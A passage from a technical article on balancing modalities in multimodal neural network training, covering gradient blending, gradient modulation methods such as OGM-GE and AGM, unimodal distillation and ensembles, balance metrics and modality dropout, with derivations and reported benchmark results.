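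The standard treatments for overfitting hardly helped. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, brought frames with sound up to 72.9%, and joining the two streams partway through the network gave 72.8%. Both beat plain late fusion by about 1.5 points, but that only brings them level with video alone. Pretraining the encoders separately gave 71.7%. Two fusion designs in which one modality's features rescale the other's did worse than video alone. So did early stopping, which Wang and colleagues tried at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the usual training length. The network overfitted less but no longer learned the video properly.

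If sound starts to overfit before the network has finished learning from video, no single stopping point suits both. Gradient blending therefore gives each modality its own loss and weights that loss by how much useful learning it produces.

### The overfitting-to-generalisation ratio

Let $L^T_N$ be the average loss on the training set after $N$ epochs (passes through the data), and $L^V_N$ the average loss on held-out examples. The overfitting at that point is the gap between them, $O_N = L^V_N - L^T_N$. Over the next $n$ epochs, the gap changes by $\Delta O$ and the held-out loss falls by $\Delta G$:

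$$\Delta O = O_{N+n} - O_N, \qquad \Delta G = L^V_N - L^V_{N+n}, \qquad \text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|.$$

Suppose the training and held-out losses both start at 2.0, then fall to 1.6 and 1.7. The held-out loss has fallen by 0.3 and the gap between the losses has grown to 0.1, so the network's overfitting-to-generalisation ratio (OGR) is 0.1/0.3, or one third.

Wang and colleagues minimise this ratio at a single training step by finding the mixture of candidate gradients that adds the least overfitting for the progress it makes. Training can't simply minimise the ratio over a whole run, because a network that has learned very little also has a very small gap.

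### Deriving the weights

Let $L^*$ be the true loss, the one the network would have on unlimited new data. The gradient of the training loss is then the true gradient plus an error specific to the training set:

$$\nabla L^T = \nabla L^* + \epsilon.$$

A small step against a candidate gradient $v_k$ lowers the true loss by an amount proportional to $G_k = \langle \nabla L^*, v_k \rangle$, where the brackets denote the inner product. The same step widens the gap between the two losses in proportion to $\epsilon_k = \langle \epsilon, v_k \rangle$. For a mixture $\sum_k w_k v_k$, the gains and the overfitting terms add up with the same weights, so the quantity to minimise is

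$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_k w_k \epsilon_k\right)^2\right]}{\left(\sum_k w_k G_k\right)^2}.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves this unchanged. That makes it possible to fix the gain at $\sum_k w_k G_k = 1$ and minimise only the numerator, which is the variance of the overfitting term if that term averages zero. Expanded, the numerator is

$$\sum_k \sum_j w_k w_j\, \mathbb{E}[\epsilon_k \epsilon_j].$$

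The derivation now assumes that overfitting is uncorrelated across the candidates, so that $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_k \epsilon_j] = 0$ whenever $k \neq j$. Only the squared terms remain, and with $\sigma_k^2 = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon_k^2]$ the problem becomes

$$\text{minimise } \sum_k w_k^2 \sigma_k^2 \quad \text{subject to } \sum_k w_k G_k = 1.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ handles the constraint. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives $2 w_k \sigma_k^2 = \lambda G_k$, so each weight is proportional to $G_k / \sigma_k^2$. In practice nobody knows $\sigma_k^2$, and the algorithm replaces it with the square of the measured overfitting, $O_k^2$. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are

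$$w_k = \frac{G_k / O_k^2}{\sum_j G_j / O_j^2}.$$

(The normalising constant printed in the proposition has a stray factor of two, which would make the weights sum to two. The weights that Wang and colleagues report for their experiments do sum to one.)

Here is an invented example with three candidates: a loss for video frames (RGB), a loss for audio, and the joint loss.

| Loss | G | O | G/O² | Weight |
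|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30.0 | 0.61 |
| Audio | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| Joint | 0.32 | 0.16 | 12.5 | 0.25 |

The joint loss produces the largest gain on new examples but gets less than half the weight of RGB, because it overfits 1.6 times as much and the rule squares that factor. If each O is the typical size of the overfitting term, the optimal blend has a ratio of 0.27, which is modestly better than 0.33 for RGB alone and 0.31 for equal weights.

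That improvement depends on overfitting being uncorrelated across the three losses. If they all overfit in perfect step, the same weights give a ratio of 0.43, and RGB alone would be the better choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong correlation breaks their assumption, but reply that blending then has little to offer anyway. They also derive weights for the correlated case from the full matrix of the terms $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_k \epsilon_j]$, but their algorithm doesn't use these weights. Their evidence that the correlations are usually small comes from what they call informal experiments. The correlations may be larger than they suggest, because the joint loss trains the same encoders as the separate losses, and an encoder that memorises training clips will affect both.

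### One head per modality, plus a joint head

To get separate gradients, the network needs separate predictions. Each encoder gets its own head, a small classifier that sees only that encoder's features, and a joint head sees all the features together. With $k$ modalities there are $k+1$ losses, and training minimises their weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{blend}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} w_i L_i.$$

An encoder then learns from its own head and from the joint head at once. In the laziness account, an encoder's training signal fades once the other modality has already got the answer right. The signal from an encoder's own head doesn't fade in that way, because that head has nothing else to rely on. (Modality dropout has a similar effect, since it also makes the network answer from one input.)

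The weights come from trial runs:

1. Hold out part of the training data. Wang and colleagues held out 8% on Kinetics.
2. For each of the $k+1$ heads, copy the current network and train the copy on that head's loss alone for a set number of epochs.
3. Measure G and O for each copy, using either losses or accuracies.
4. Compute the weights with the formula above.

The offline version does this once, before training, and keeps the weights fixed. The online version repeats it during training, after the first ten epochs on Kinetics and then every five. Its weights changed a great deal. Between epochs 15 and 20, nearly all the weight went to the video head, so the method was in effect training the video encoder alone. At epoch 25, nearly all of it went to the joint head.

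### Results on Kinetics

Training on video frames alone scored 72.6%, while ordinary joint training on frames and sound scored 71.7% (71.4% elsewhere in the paper). Offline blending raised the joint score to 74.7%, and online blending raised it to 75.8%. Three offline runs from different starting weights varied by about 0.2 points.

The offline weights were 0.63 for video, 0.01 for sound and 0.36 for the joint head. As a rough check on the rule, using the published accuracy on new clips as G and the gap between training and new-clip accuracy as O gives 0.65, 0.01 and 0.33. In the network that combined frames with optical flow, the flow head got a weight of 0.50 and the frames head 0.31, although flow alone is ten points less accurate. The same calculation also gives flow the larger weight, because its gap is 13 points against 17 for frames.

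With these weights, gradient blending is an odd way to fix the neglect of a modality. On Kinetics it gives the most weight to the modality that already generalises best and almost none to the separate audio loss, so the audio encoder learns mainly through the joint head. The method corrects overfitting, and it helps a neglected modality only if that modality generalises well.

Still, blending raised accuracy for optical flow with sound from 58.3% to 66.3%, above the 62.1% for flow alone. With all three inputs, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.9%, but this was only 0.2 points above frames and sound, so optical flow added almost nothing. The classes that gained most over video alone were mostly ones with a distinctive sound, such as beatboxing and whistling. A few, including moving furniture and cleaning floors, gained even though sound alone almost never identified them.

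The most useful ablation separates the effect of adding heads from the effect of weighting them. With the same three heads and equal weights, the network scored 70.8% on Kinetics, below ordinary joint training, so the gain on Kinetics came from the weights. When Wang and colleagues let the network learn the weights, it shifted weight towards the joint head, which had the lowest training loss, and ended up close to ordinary joint training.

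On other data the weights mattered less. On a set of sports videos, equal weights scored 62.1%, blending 62.8% and video alone 62.7%. On a set of labelled sounds, blending produced nearly equal weights and performed about the same as equal weighting.

Gradient blending also raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.1% with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the learning rate for each weight, even though the method's derivation assumes one rate for all the gradients. It helped less where there was less overfitting to correct. With fusion partway through the network, the gain was 0.8 points. With much deeper encoders, blending beat video alone by 1.3 points when training started from scratch, and by 0.8 points when the video encoder had first trained on a very large collection of web videos.

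Another test bears more directly on the theory. At regular points during online training, the researchers saved the network and continued training from each snapshot twice, once with blending and once without. They then froze the encoders and retrained only the classifier, to compare what each version had learned. The blended version did better at every snapshot, though the margin was small at epoch 25, as expected when nearly all the weight is on the joint head.

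### Costs and noisy estimates

With two modalities, the offline version needs three trial runs before the real one. The single-modality runs take less compute than the joint run, and estimating the weights on a quarter of Kinetics barely changed them, so the total can be well below four times the compute of one joint run. The extra compute is still large for a big model. *MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) adjusts learning rates instead, and lists avoiding this pretraining as an advantage. Having to hold out data is a smaller drawback, but it hurts most when data is scarce, which is also when overfitting is worst.

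Noise in the estimates is harder to fix. Because the formula divides by the square of O, a small error in a small O changes the weight a lot. In the invented example, measuring RGB's overfitting as 0.08 instead of 0.10 raises its weight from 0.61 to 0.71, and measuring it as 0.12 lowers it to 0.52. If a head's O is measured near zero, that head gets almost all the weight. A head that gets worse on held-out data has a negative G, so the formula gives it a negative weight. The offline algorithm also departs from the theorem. It squares one measurement from an entire trial run, whereas the theorem concerns the average squared overfitting of a single step.

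Gradient blending does show instability across repeated runs on smaller datasets. In *Rethinking Multi-Modal Learning from Gradient Uncertainty*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared it with uniform weighting over many runs with the same settings on CREMA-D, the set of clips labelled with emotions. Blending was slightly better in most runs and worse in a few when the gradients from the separate and joint losses didn't conflict, but worse in most runs when they conflicted.

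### Later tests disagree

Other groups have since used gradient blending as a baseline, and their results on CREMA-D differ widely. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout found that it raised accuracy from 62.6% to 71.8%. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, measured a rise from 65.5% to 71.6%, and gains on all six of their other datasets. But Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, measured 61.1% with blending and 61.6% without, averaged over five runs. Across their seven classification datasets, blending did slightly better on two and worse on five, by at most 1.3 points. Their linear probes also suggest that blending made the weaker encoder worse on CREMA-D.

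Tuning may explain some of this. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout tried 80 combinations of settings for each method and reported the best, while Vo and colleagues kept each method's published settings. But tuning can't easily explain why Vo and colleagues' results differ from those of Xu and colleagues, who found a gain of six points with the same type of encoder, optimiser and learning rate. The number of video frames per clip also affects results on this dataset, and the papers may have implemented the weight estimate differently.

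A comparison with ordinary joint training also can't show whether a gain comes from the weights or the extra heads. One result from Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout suggests that the heads can be enough. On LUMA, a set of images paired with spoken labels, blending scored 98.5%. The same kind of network with unweighted separate losses, and without the method they propose, scored 98.7%. The difference is too small to rank the two, but unlike on Kinetics, the estimated weights gave no visible benefit.

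Xu and colleagues also used gradient blending to test whether networks are more accurate when they use their inputs more evenly. They varied the method's settings on CREMA-D and tracked accuracy and each modality's contribution. Reducing a severe imbalance improved accuracy at first, but further balancing lowered it, which they attributed to undervaluing the more informative modality. Weighting by generalisation has an advantage here because it doesn't aim for equal contributions.

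### Transformers and large vision-language models

The original experiments used convolutional networks. Most current models are transformers, which use attention to combine information across a sequence, and gradient blending has improved these only slightly. For film posters with plot summaries, where a pretrained transformer processed the text, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout found that blending raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 63.3 to 64.3. For recipes with photographs, Xu and colleagues found a rise from 91.7% to 92.6%. They also tested CMU-MOSEI, a set of clips with audio, video and text, using transformers for all three inputs, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.6%. Text alone scored 80.6%, so the blended network still did worse than its best single input. *AIM* (2025) compared several balancing methods on a related dataset, using small transformers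 trained from scratch, and found them generally less effective in that setting.

*Moving Beyond More Views* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version of the method to train a transformer that judges a person's skill from a head-mounted camera and several fixed ones. It drops G to make training more stable and weights each branch by the inverse of its overfitting alone, updating the weights every epoch. Blending by itself raised accuracy from 48.4% to 48.6%. Accuracy reached 51.0% only when each branch's features were also compressed to remove redundant information. Both branches take video and the features come from a frozen encoder, so the setup differs somewhat from the original problem.

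As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested gradient blending on a large vision-language model. Xu and colleagues noted in 2025 that balancing methods in general had been limited to traditional networks and fairly small datasets.

The extra computation is one likely reason, but the method is also poorly suited to these models. It needs each modality to be able to predict the answer alone. An image without its question doesn't determine an answer, so an image-only head would have nothing sensible to learn. A text-only head would learn to guess the answer from the question, which is the habit a remedy should discourage. Wang and colleagues set aside tasks that need both inputs, since these have no single-modality baseline that a multimodal model could fall short of. And because a language model processes image and text tokens together, there is no clean place to attach separate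 heads. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes this coupling as an obstacle to measuring what each modality contributes.

The closest experiments balance gradients without measuring generalisation. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) adjusts the image and text gradients while fine-tuning a model that produces both images and text. It improved one measure of image quality by up to 44.9% over ordinary fine-tuning and made the text slightly better, but answers could become less helpful on tasks that depend mostly on language. Two older methods that reweight losses often gave unstable or worse results in the same tests.

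Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026), in *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, fine-tuned BLIP, a comparatively small vision-language model, to caption underwater, aerial and medical images. In one condition, they rescaled the gradients at every step so that the image encoder and the language decoder had equally large gradients per parameter. With identical settings, this produced the best captions of any method on one dataset and the worst of the five full fine-tuning methods on another. Lowering the learning rate came within a few points of the best method on all three datasets. Gradient blending does not aim for equal gradients and would allow very unequal ones if one pathway generalised better, so these results don't show how well weighting by generalisation would perform.

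## Slowing the dominant modality or teaching each encoder separately

Gradient blending changes how much each loss counts. Other remedies change how far each encoder's weights move at every training step, or give each encoder a target based only on its own input. Both of these remedies address a problem in joint training, where the encoders share one error signal and one encoder has little to learn from once the other's output is enough to predict the answer.

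### Adjusting gradients during training

The conditional utilization rate, which Wu and colleagues used to show that networks neglect an input, requires a finished network and a test set, so it can't guide training. To rebalance a network while it is still learning, they track its conditional learning speed instead. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the branch that reads modality $m_0$, and $\theta_0'$ the fusion weights that bring information from $m_1$ into that branch's prediction. For any set of weights $\theta$, they add up the squared size of the gradient relative to the squared size of the weights over the first $t$ steps:

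$$U(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\lVert G_i \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_i \rVert^2},$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient for those weights at step $i$. The conditional learning speed for $m_1$ given $m_0$ is then

$$\log U(\theta_0') - \log U(\theta_0).$$

A high value means that the branch is learning mainly through what the other modality supplies.

The algorithm computes this speed in both directions and takes the difference. After one epoch of ordinary training, it runs five rebalancing steps whenever the difference exceeds a set tolerance. In these steps, the branch for the slower modality receives the average fusion signal from recent examples instead of the signal for the current example. The branch can then lower its loss only by learning from its own input.

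On the coloured digits, where colour predicts the digit in training but hardly at all in testing, guided rebalancing raised accuracy from 45.3% to 91.0%. The gains were much smaller on 3D objects (90.1% to 91.4%) and hand gestures (79.8% to 80.2%), and the gesture gain is within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the rebalancing steps at random. Random rebalancing was much less accurate than the guided version on the digits (74.1%) but equally accurate on the 3D objects. On gestures, it used the two inputs more evenly than the guided version but was no more accurate.

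A simpler method works without extra fusion modules. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, compare how confident each half of the network is in the correct answer. The final classifier in a late-fusion network has a separate block of weights for each modality, so each block can make its own rough prediction. For a batch of clips with sound ($a$) and video ($v$), let $s_i^a$ and $s_i^v$ be the probabilities that the two blocks give to the correct class of clip $i$. The discrepancy ratio for video is

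$$\rho^v = \frac{\sum_i s_i^v}{\sum_i s_i^a},$$

and the ratio for sound is its inverse. The method then multiplies the gradient of each encoder $u$ by

$$k^u = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha \rho^u) & \text{if } \rho^u > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and sound is twice as confident as video, the audio encoder takes steps about a quarter of the usual size. Even a tiny lead cuts its steps to 54%, because the formula jumps as soon as the ratio passes 1. The video encoder's steps stay the same. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), a later version of this work, explains that training as a whole slows down, which gives the weaker modality more time to learn.

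Smaller gradients also vary less from batch to batch, and that random variation often helps a network do well on new data. Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise with the same covariance as the gradient. They call this step generalisation enhancement and the full method OGM-GE.

On CREMA-D, OGM-GE raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9%. Adding only its noise to ordinary joint training, without balancing, gave 60.2%, and gradient modulation without noise gave 59.0%. The two effects overlap heavily, and most of the improvement doesn't require balancing. On VGG-Sound, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 50.3% with noise alone and to 50.6% with the full method.

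OGM-GE needs a separate prediction from each modality, which is hard to get when the network mixes its inputs early. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, get around this by replacing inputs with zeros. If $\phi(x_1, x_2)$ is the network's output, the part they attribute to the first modality is

$$\phi^1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x_1, x_2) - \phi(0, x_2) + \phi(x_1, 0)\right].$$

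The parts for the two modalities add up to the full output. Adaptive gradient modulation (AGM) then scores each part by $s^m$, the average log-probability it gives to the correct class. With two modalities, the update signal for modality $m$ is multiplied by

$$\kappa^m = \exp\left(-\alpha\,(r^m - \tau^m)\right), \qquad r^m = e^{s^m - s^{m'}}, \qquad \tau^m = e^{\hat s^m - \hat s^{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the other modality and $\hat s$ is the running average of the score over training so far. A modality slows down when its lead is larger than its average lead, and speeds up when its lead is smaller.

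Li and colleagues report that scores on CREMA-D rose from 61.1% to 78.5% with late fusion and from 61.9% to 81.5% with early fusion. Gains on their other datasets were between about 1 and 2.4 points. The CREMA-D gains are so large partly because both fused models started well below video alone, which scored 75.9%.

They also measured how AGM changed the competition between modalities. They trained a linear predictor to recover the outputs of a network trained on one modality alone from the joint network's features, and used the share it couldn't recover as the measure of competition. On CREMA-D, this share fell from 0.76 to 0.51 for video but rose from 0.46 to 0.66 for sound. AGM had shifted the network towards video, the more informative input, at the expense of sound.

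### Learning from separately trained encoders

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that encoders trained with OGM-GE still do worse than encoders trained alone. Du and colleagues instead start from separately trained encoders and propose two ways to use them.

Uni-Modal Teacher (UMT) trains one network per modality, freezes it, and uses its features as a target for the matching encoder in a new joint network. The loss is

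$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_m \mathrm{MSE}\left(f^m, f^m_{\text{pre}}\right),$$

where $f^m$ is the joint network's features for modality $m$, $f^m_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen network's features for the same input, and MSE is the mean squared error. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what another computes. The second term doesn't fade when the other modality already gives the right answer. It needs a large weight to have much effect. On VGG-Sound, accuracy was 49.5% with $\lambda$ at 0 or 1, and 53.5% with $\lambda$ at 50.

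Uni-Modal Ensemble (UME) trains a separate model for each modality and averages their predictions. Because there is no joint network, one modality can't be neglected in favor of another during training, but the models also can't learn features that exist only in the relation between the inputs.

To choose between them, Du and colleagues freeze the separately trained encoders and train one linear classifier on their combined features. They compare its accuracy with that of averaging the separate models' predictions. They choose UMT if the classifier does better, which suggests that the inputs benefit from interacting, and UME if averaging does better.

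| Dataset | Linear classifier | Averaged predictions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound | 51.0% | 46.1% | UMT |
| Kinetics | 76.4% | 74.8% | UMT |
| UCF101 | 84.4% | 86.8% | UME |
| ModelNet40 (3D objects) | 91.7% | 91.9% | UME |

The choice matters because averaging would do worse on VGG-Sound than ordinary joint training, which scored 49.5%. On UCF101, however, UME beat every joint method that Du and colleagues tried, including gradient blending (83.0%) and OGM-GE (84.0%).

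But the test can't show why the classifier scores lower. On UCF101 the jointly trained classifier made poor use of good features, so a low score doesn't prove that interactions between the inputs can't help. Du and colleagues do have some other evidence for this dataset. Joint training scored higher than the sum of the two separate accuracies in some classes of VGG-Sound and Kinetics, but they found no such class in UCF101. The margin on ModelNet40 is also very small.

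### Better joint scores from worse encoders

The clearest evidence on whether balancing repairs the encoders comes from the linear probes by Du and colleagues:

| Encoder | Trained alone | Ordinary joint training | Gradient blending | OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, video frames | 23.17% | 15.56% | 17.69% | 15.60% |
| VGG-Sound, audio | 45.15% | 43.44% | 43.90% | 41.95% |
| UCF101, video frames | 77.08% | 75.66% | 74.91% | 73.54% |
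| UCF101, optical flow | 74.99% | 48.08% | 44.49% | 65.03% |

Neither remedy brought any of the four encoders up to the level of separate training. Gradient blending recovered a little over a quarter of what the VGG-Sound video encoder had lost, but made the optical-flow encoder worse. OGM-GE recovered almost two thirds of what the optical-flow encoder had lost but did not help the VGG-Sound video encoder. It also weakened the stronger encoder on both datasets, which is predictable because it slows that encoder's training.

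On VGG-Sound, UMT's encoders scored 24.4% for video and 45.9% for audio, slightly better than separate training. On Kinetics, its audio encoder improved from 18.3% to 21.6% but stayed below the 23.5% from separate training.

On UCF101, gradient blending raised the joint network's accuracy from 82.3% to 83.0%, even though both of its encoders did worse on the probes. This is possible because probe accuracy measures only how many examples an encoder gets right, whereas a joint network benefits most when its encoders get different examples right.

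Suppose an audio encoder identifies 60 of 100 clips. One video encoder identifies 50, of which the audio encoder misses only 5. Another identifies only 40, but the audio encoder misses 20 of them. A perfect fusion layer would identify 65 clips with the first video encoder and 80 with the second. Real fusion layers are imperfect, so the joint score can also rise because the final classifier improves, even if the encoders don't change. A probe on one encoder also can't detect information that is useful only when combined with the other encoder's output.

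Du and colleagues checked how much of UMT's gain came from its encoders. A new classifier on top of frozen, separately trained encoders scored 50.95% on VGG-Sound. When they first used distillation to make these encoders better than UMT's, the score rose to 52.98%. UMT reached 53.46% with slightly weaker encoders. Better encoders therefore account for most of the 2.5-point gain, and joint training seems to add about half a point.

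More recent work has produced an even larger mismatch between joint accuracy and the accuracy of a single branch. Gradient-guided distillation, introduced in *G2D* (Rakib and Bagavathi, 2025), also trains a joint network to match separately trained ones, but it distils both features and predictions. It first trains the modality whose separate network is least confident, keeping the other encoders fixed, and later trains all the encoders together. It reached 85.9% on CREMA-D, the best joint score in the paper's comparison, against 67.5% for ordinary joint training. The accuracy of the video branch rose from 27.4% to 72.7%, but that of the audio branch fell from 60.0% to 56.5%.

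The schedule alone raised the accuracy of ordinary joint training to 80.8%, but its benefit is hard to separate from that of longer training. With the distillation loss, accuracy was 78.6% after 150 epochs of joint training alone, and 85.9% when the video encoder was first trained alone for 150 epochs. Rakib and Bagavathi don't report results for 300 epochs of joint training. On VGG-Sound, their method and UMT were practically tied, at 53.82% and 53.78%.

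### Why the dominant encoder also gets worse

Ordinary joint training weakened all four encoders in the probe results, including the stronger one in each pair. Suppression of the weak modality by the dominant one can't explain this alone, because it should leave the dominant encoder unharmed. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) traces the damage to fusion.

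The argument applies the shared error factor, $1-p$, to both encoders. In a two-class problem, suppose sound alone gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the correct class, and video alone gives 3 to 1. Adding their scores multiplies the odds to give 12 to 1. The error that drives learning is 0.20 for sound alone and 0.25 for video alone, but only 0.08 for the two together. Both encoders therefore lose more than half of their learning signal, and video loses a larger share than sound.

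Fusion shrinks an encoder's gradient only if the other modality already favours the correct class, although Wei and colleagues claim to prove that it always does. When video favours the wrong class, the error grows and the audio encoder receives a larger gradient. In their CREMA-D experiment, though, the measured factor by which fusion scaled the gradient stayed below 1 throughout and was close to zero after about 20 epochs.

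Their remedy trains the encoders and the fusion layers with separate losses. The joint loss updates only the fusion layers and the classifier, because its gradient stops before it reaches the encoders. Each encoder learns from its own loss, which they compute by setting the other modality's features to zero and which does not update the fusion layers.

| Training on CREMA-D | Audio branch | Video branch | Joint accuracy |
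|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality alone | 62.18% | 68.23% | |
| Ordinary joint training | 59.62% | 36.71% | 65.10% |
| OGM-GE | 57.76% | 40.09% | 68.82% |
| Disentangled gradient learning | 63.12% | 69.11% | 77.48% |

Slowing the audio encoder therefore made an existing problem slightly worse. This fits the same group's earlier finding that strengthening the audio branch's training signal improves accuracy on CREMA-D. Stopping the joint gradient at the encoders raised accuracy to 73.3% on its own, and keeping the separate losses out of the fusion layers raised it to 74.2%.

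Training the encoders separately probably has a drawback that these experiments don't test. An encoder that never receives the joint gradient can't learn features that are useless alone but informative in combination. Du and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the label depends only on how the two inputs relate, and there the encoders would learn nothing from their separate losses.

Multi-objective optimisation keeps the joint gradient and aims to prevent it from conflicting with the gradients of the separate losses. Suppose the joint loss has the gradient $(3, 0)$ and a separate loss has $(-1, 1)$. A small step opposite their sum, $(2, 1)$, lowers the joint loss but raises the separate one. Weighting the gradients 0.3 and 0.7 gives $(0.2, 0.7)$, and a small step opposite that lowers both losses. MMPareto, a method by Yake Wei and Di Hu, looks for a shared direction of this kind.

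In *Reconcile Gradient Modulation for Harmony Multimodal Learning*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient imbalance and conflict have to be handled together, because balancing the gradients can make them conflict more. Their method rescales gradients that agree and rotates conflicting ones towards a right angle, so that neither undoes the other. It needs no separate losses.

### Does balance predict accuracy?

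Nearly every paper reports that its own method performs best, so comparisons under common settings are more informative. The broadest, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers 17 methods on seven datasets. It isn't fully independent, since its senior author, Di Hu, also worked on OGM-GE and MMPareto. Almost all the methods beat ordinary joint training. MMPareto came first on three datasets, including CREMA-D at 80.0%, and UMT came first on VGG-Sound at 51.6%. The benchmark didn't include UME, the plain average of separate models, so it can't show whether the more complicated methods beat it.

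Gradient modulation helped less than it did in the original papers. OGM without the added noise gained 2.3 points on CREMA-D, compared with 7.3 in Peng and colleagues' tests. AGM gained 6.1 points, compared with 17.3 in its own paper. Wei and colleagues measured a 4.5-point gain for AGM, and Gao and colleagues measured 2.7. The reported gains for OGM-GE also tend to be smaller where ordinary joint training scores higher, so some of the original improvement probably came from weak baselines.

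Methods that adjust the optimisation, including OGM and AGM, needed about twice as much computation on average as methods that change the training objective. Xu and colleagues conclude that no method yet achieves good accuracy with little computation.

They measure imbalance with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among contributors. They blank out inputs, record the accuracy $v$ for each combination, and average how much each modality adds. With two modalities, the difference between the Shapley values simplifies to

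$$|\phi_1 - \phi_2| = |v(1) - v(2)|,$$

which is just the gap in accuracy when the network uses one input at a time. By this measure, a network with two equally bad branches is perfectly balanced. On VGG-Sound, separate networks scored 41.3% with sound and 30.4% with video. Two well-trained encoders would therefore leave a gap of about 11 points, and a method could close it by making the audio branch worse. When Xu and colleagues tuned methods for the smallest possible gap, accuracy could fall below that of ordinary joint training.

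Gao and colleagues measure balance differently. They add up the squared size of each modality's updates over training, so their measure reflects how much training each one received. A score of 1 means equal shares, and −1 means that one modality received everything. They reran 12 earlier methods under one protocol, and some results on Kinetics-Sounds were:

| Method | Balance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
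| Ordinary joint training | −0.56 | 65.74% |
| PMR | 0.67 | 65.62% |
| OGM-GE | 0.71 | 67.15% |
| InfoReg | 0.64 | 72.03% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 0.77 | 72.56% |

PMR uses typical examples of each class to speed up learning in the slower modality. It changed the split between modalities from roughly 94:6 to 70:30, but accuracy didn't improve. InfoReg had almost the same balance as PMR and scored over six points higher. The most balanced method in this table is also the most accurate, but it directly adjusts the quantity that the balance score measures. Across the two comparisons, correcting a severe imbalance often helps, but a network's balance is a poor guide to its accuracy.

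### Should the inputs count equally?

Equal use is the wrong goal when one input is more informative than the other. The coloured digits are an extreme case, because a good network should nearly ignore the colour. After rebalancing, the branch for grey images reached 99.2% by itself, but the network's final answer scored only 91.0% because it gives equal weight to the branch for the uninformative input.

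Peng and colleagues accept that modalities usually contribute unequally, but OGM-GE still slows whichever one is ahead. AGM's running average partly addresses this by allowing a lasting difference between modalities. Li and colleagues found that using the running average worked better than requiring equal contributions. But the average comes from the same training run, so it can reflect an early bias. If sound keeps a constant lead from the start, its current lead equals its average lead and AGM does nothing.

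It is better to compare each encoder with a copy trained alone, as UMT does. By this standard, the audio encoder can be much better than the video encoder, as long as neither is worse than it would have been if trained alone. A model doesn't have to meet this standard to get a good joint score. Gradient-guided distillation did best on CREMA-D with an audio branch that scored five points below its separately trained copy. The standard also doesn't suit visual question answering, because the accuracy of an image encoder alone means very little there, as Du and colleagues point out.

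## Modality dropout: training with inputs missing

Uni-Modal Teacher needs a separately trained network for each input. Modality dropout provides a similar training signal with a single network by removing whole inputs at random during training. When the sound is removed, the network can lower its loss only by learning from the video, so the video encoder keeps learning even on clips where the sound would have been enough to predict the answer.

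### The algorithm and its expected loss

For each training example, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose at random which modalities to keep.
2. Replace the others with zeros, or with a learned token, a trained vector that stands for a missing input.
3. Run the network on the result and compute the loss against the usual target.

Ordinary dropout rescales the features to compensate for those it switches off. Yang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* that modality dropout doesn't need this rescaling because training also includes complete inputs, so they aren't new to the network at test time.

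Let $S$ be the set of modalities kept, $\pi(S)$ the probability of keeping exactly that set, and $L_S$ the average loss when the network sees only $S$. The expected loss is

$$L_{\text{drop}} = \sum_S \pi(S)\, L_S.$$

With two modalities that are never both removed, the expected loss under modality dropout is a weighted sum of a joint loss and one loss per modality, as in gradient blending. But the weights depend on the drop rates, whereas gradient blending sets them from measured generalisation. Gradient blending also has a separate output head for sound, which can make the best use of sound without affecting the joint prediction. In modality dropout, the same fusion layers and output head have to handle every combination of inputs.

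Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always identical, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target equals their shared value. The network predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In ordinary training, where both inputs are present, any weights that add up to 1 give zero error, so an even split does no better than relying on $x_1$ alone.

Now keep both inputs half the time and each one alone a quarter of the time. The expected squared error is

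$$E = \tfrac12(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + \tfrac14(1-w_1)^2 + \tfrac14(1-w_2)^2.$$

A network that relies on one input (weights 1 and 0) fails whenever that input is missing, so its expected error is 0.25. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.6, which reduce the expected error to 0.10. However, the network then predicts 1.2 times the target when both inputs are present, an error of 0.04 that ordinary training doesn't produce.

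The same expression can be rearranged as

$$E = \tfrac34(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 w_1w_2.$$

The last term lowers the loss when both inputs have weights of the same sign. *ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) derives an approximate version of this term for one-layer networks with any number of modalities. The term averages to zero when the inputs are uncorrelated, but when they are correlated it ties their weights together, so the network spreads its reliance over inputs that share information.

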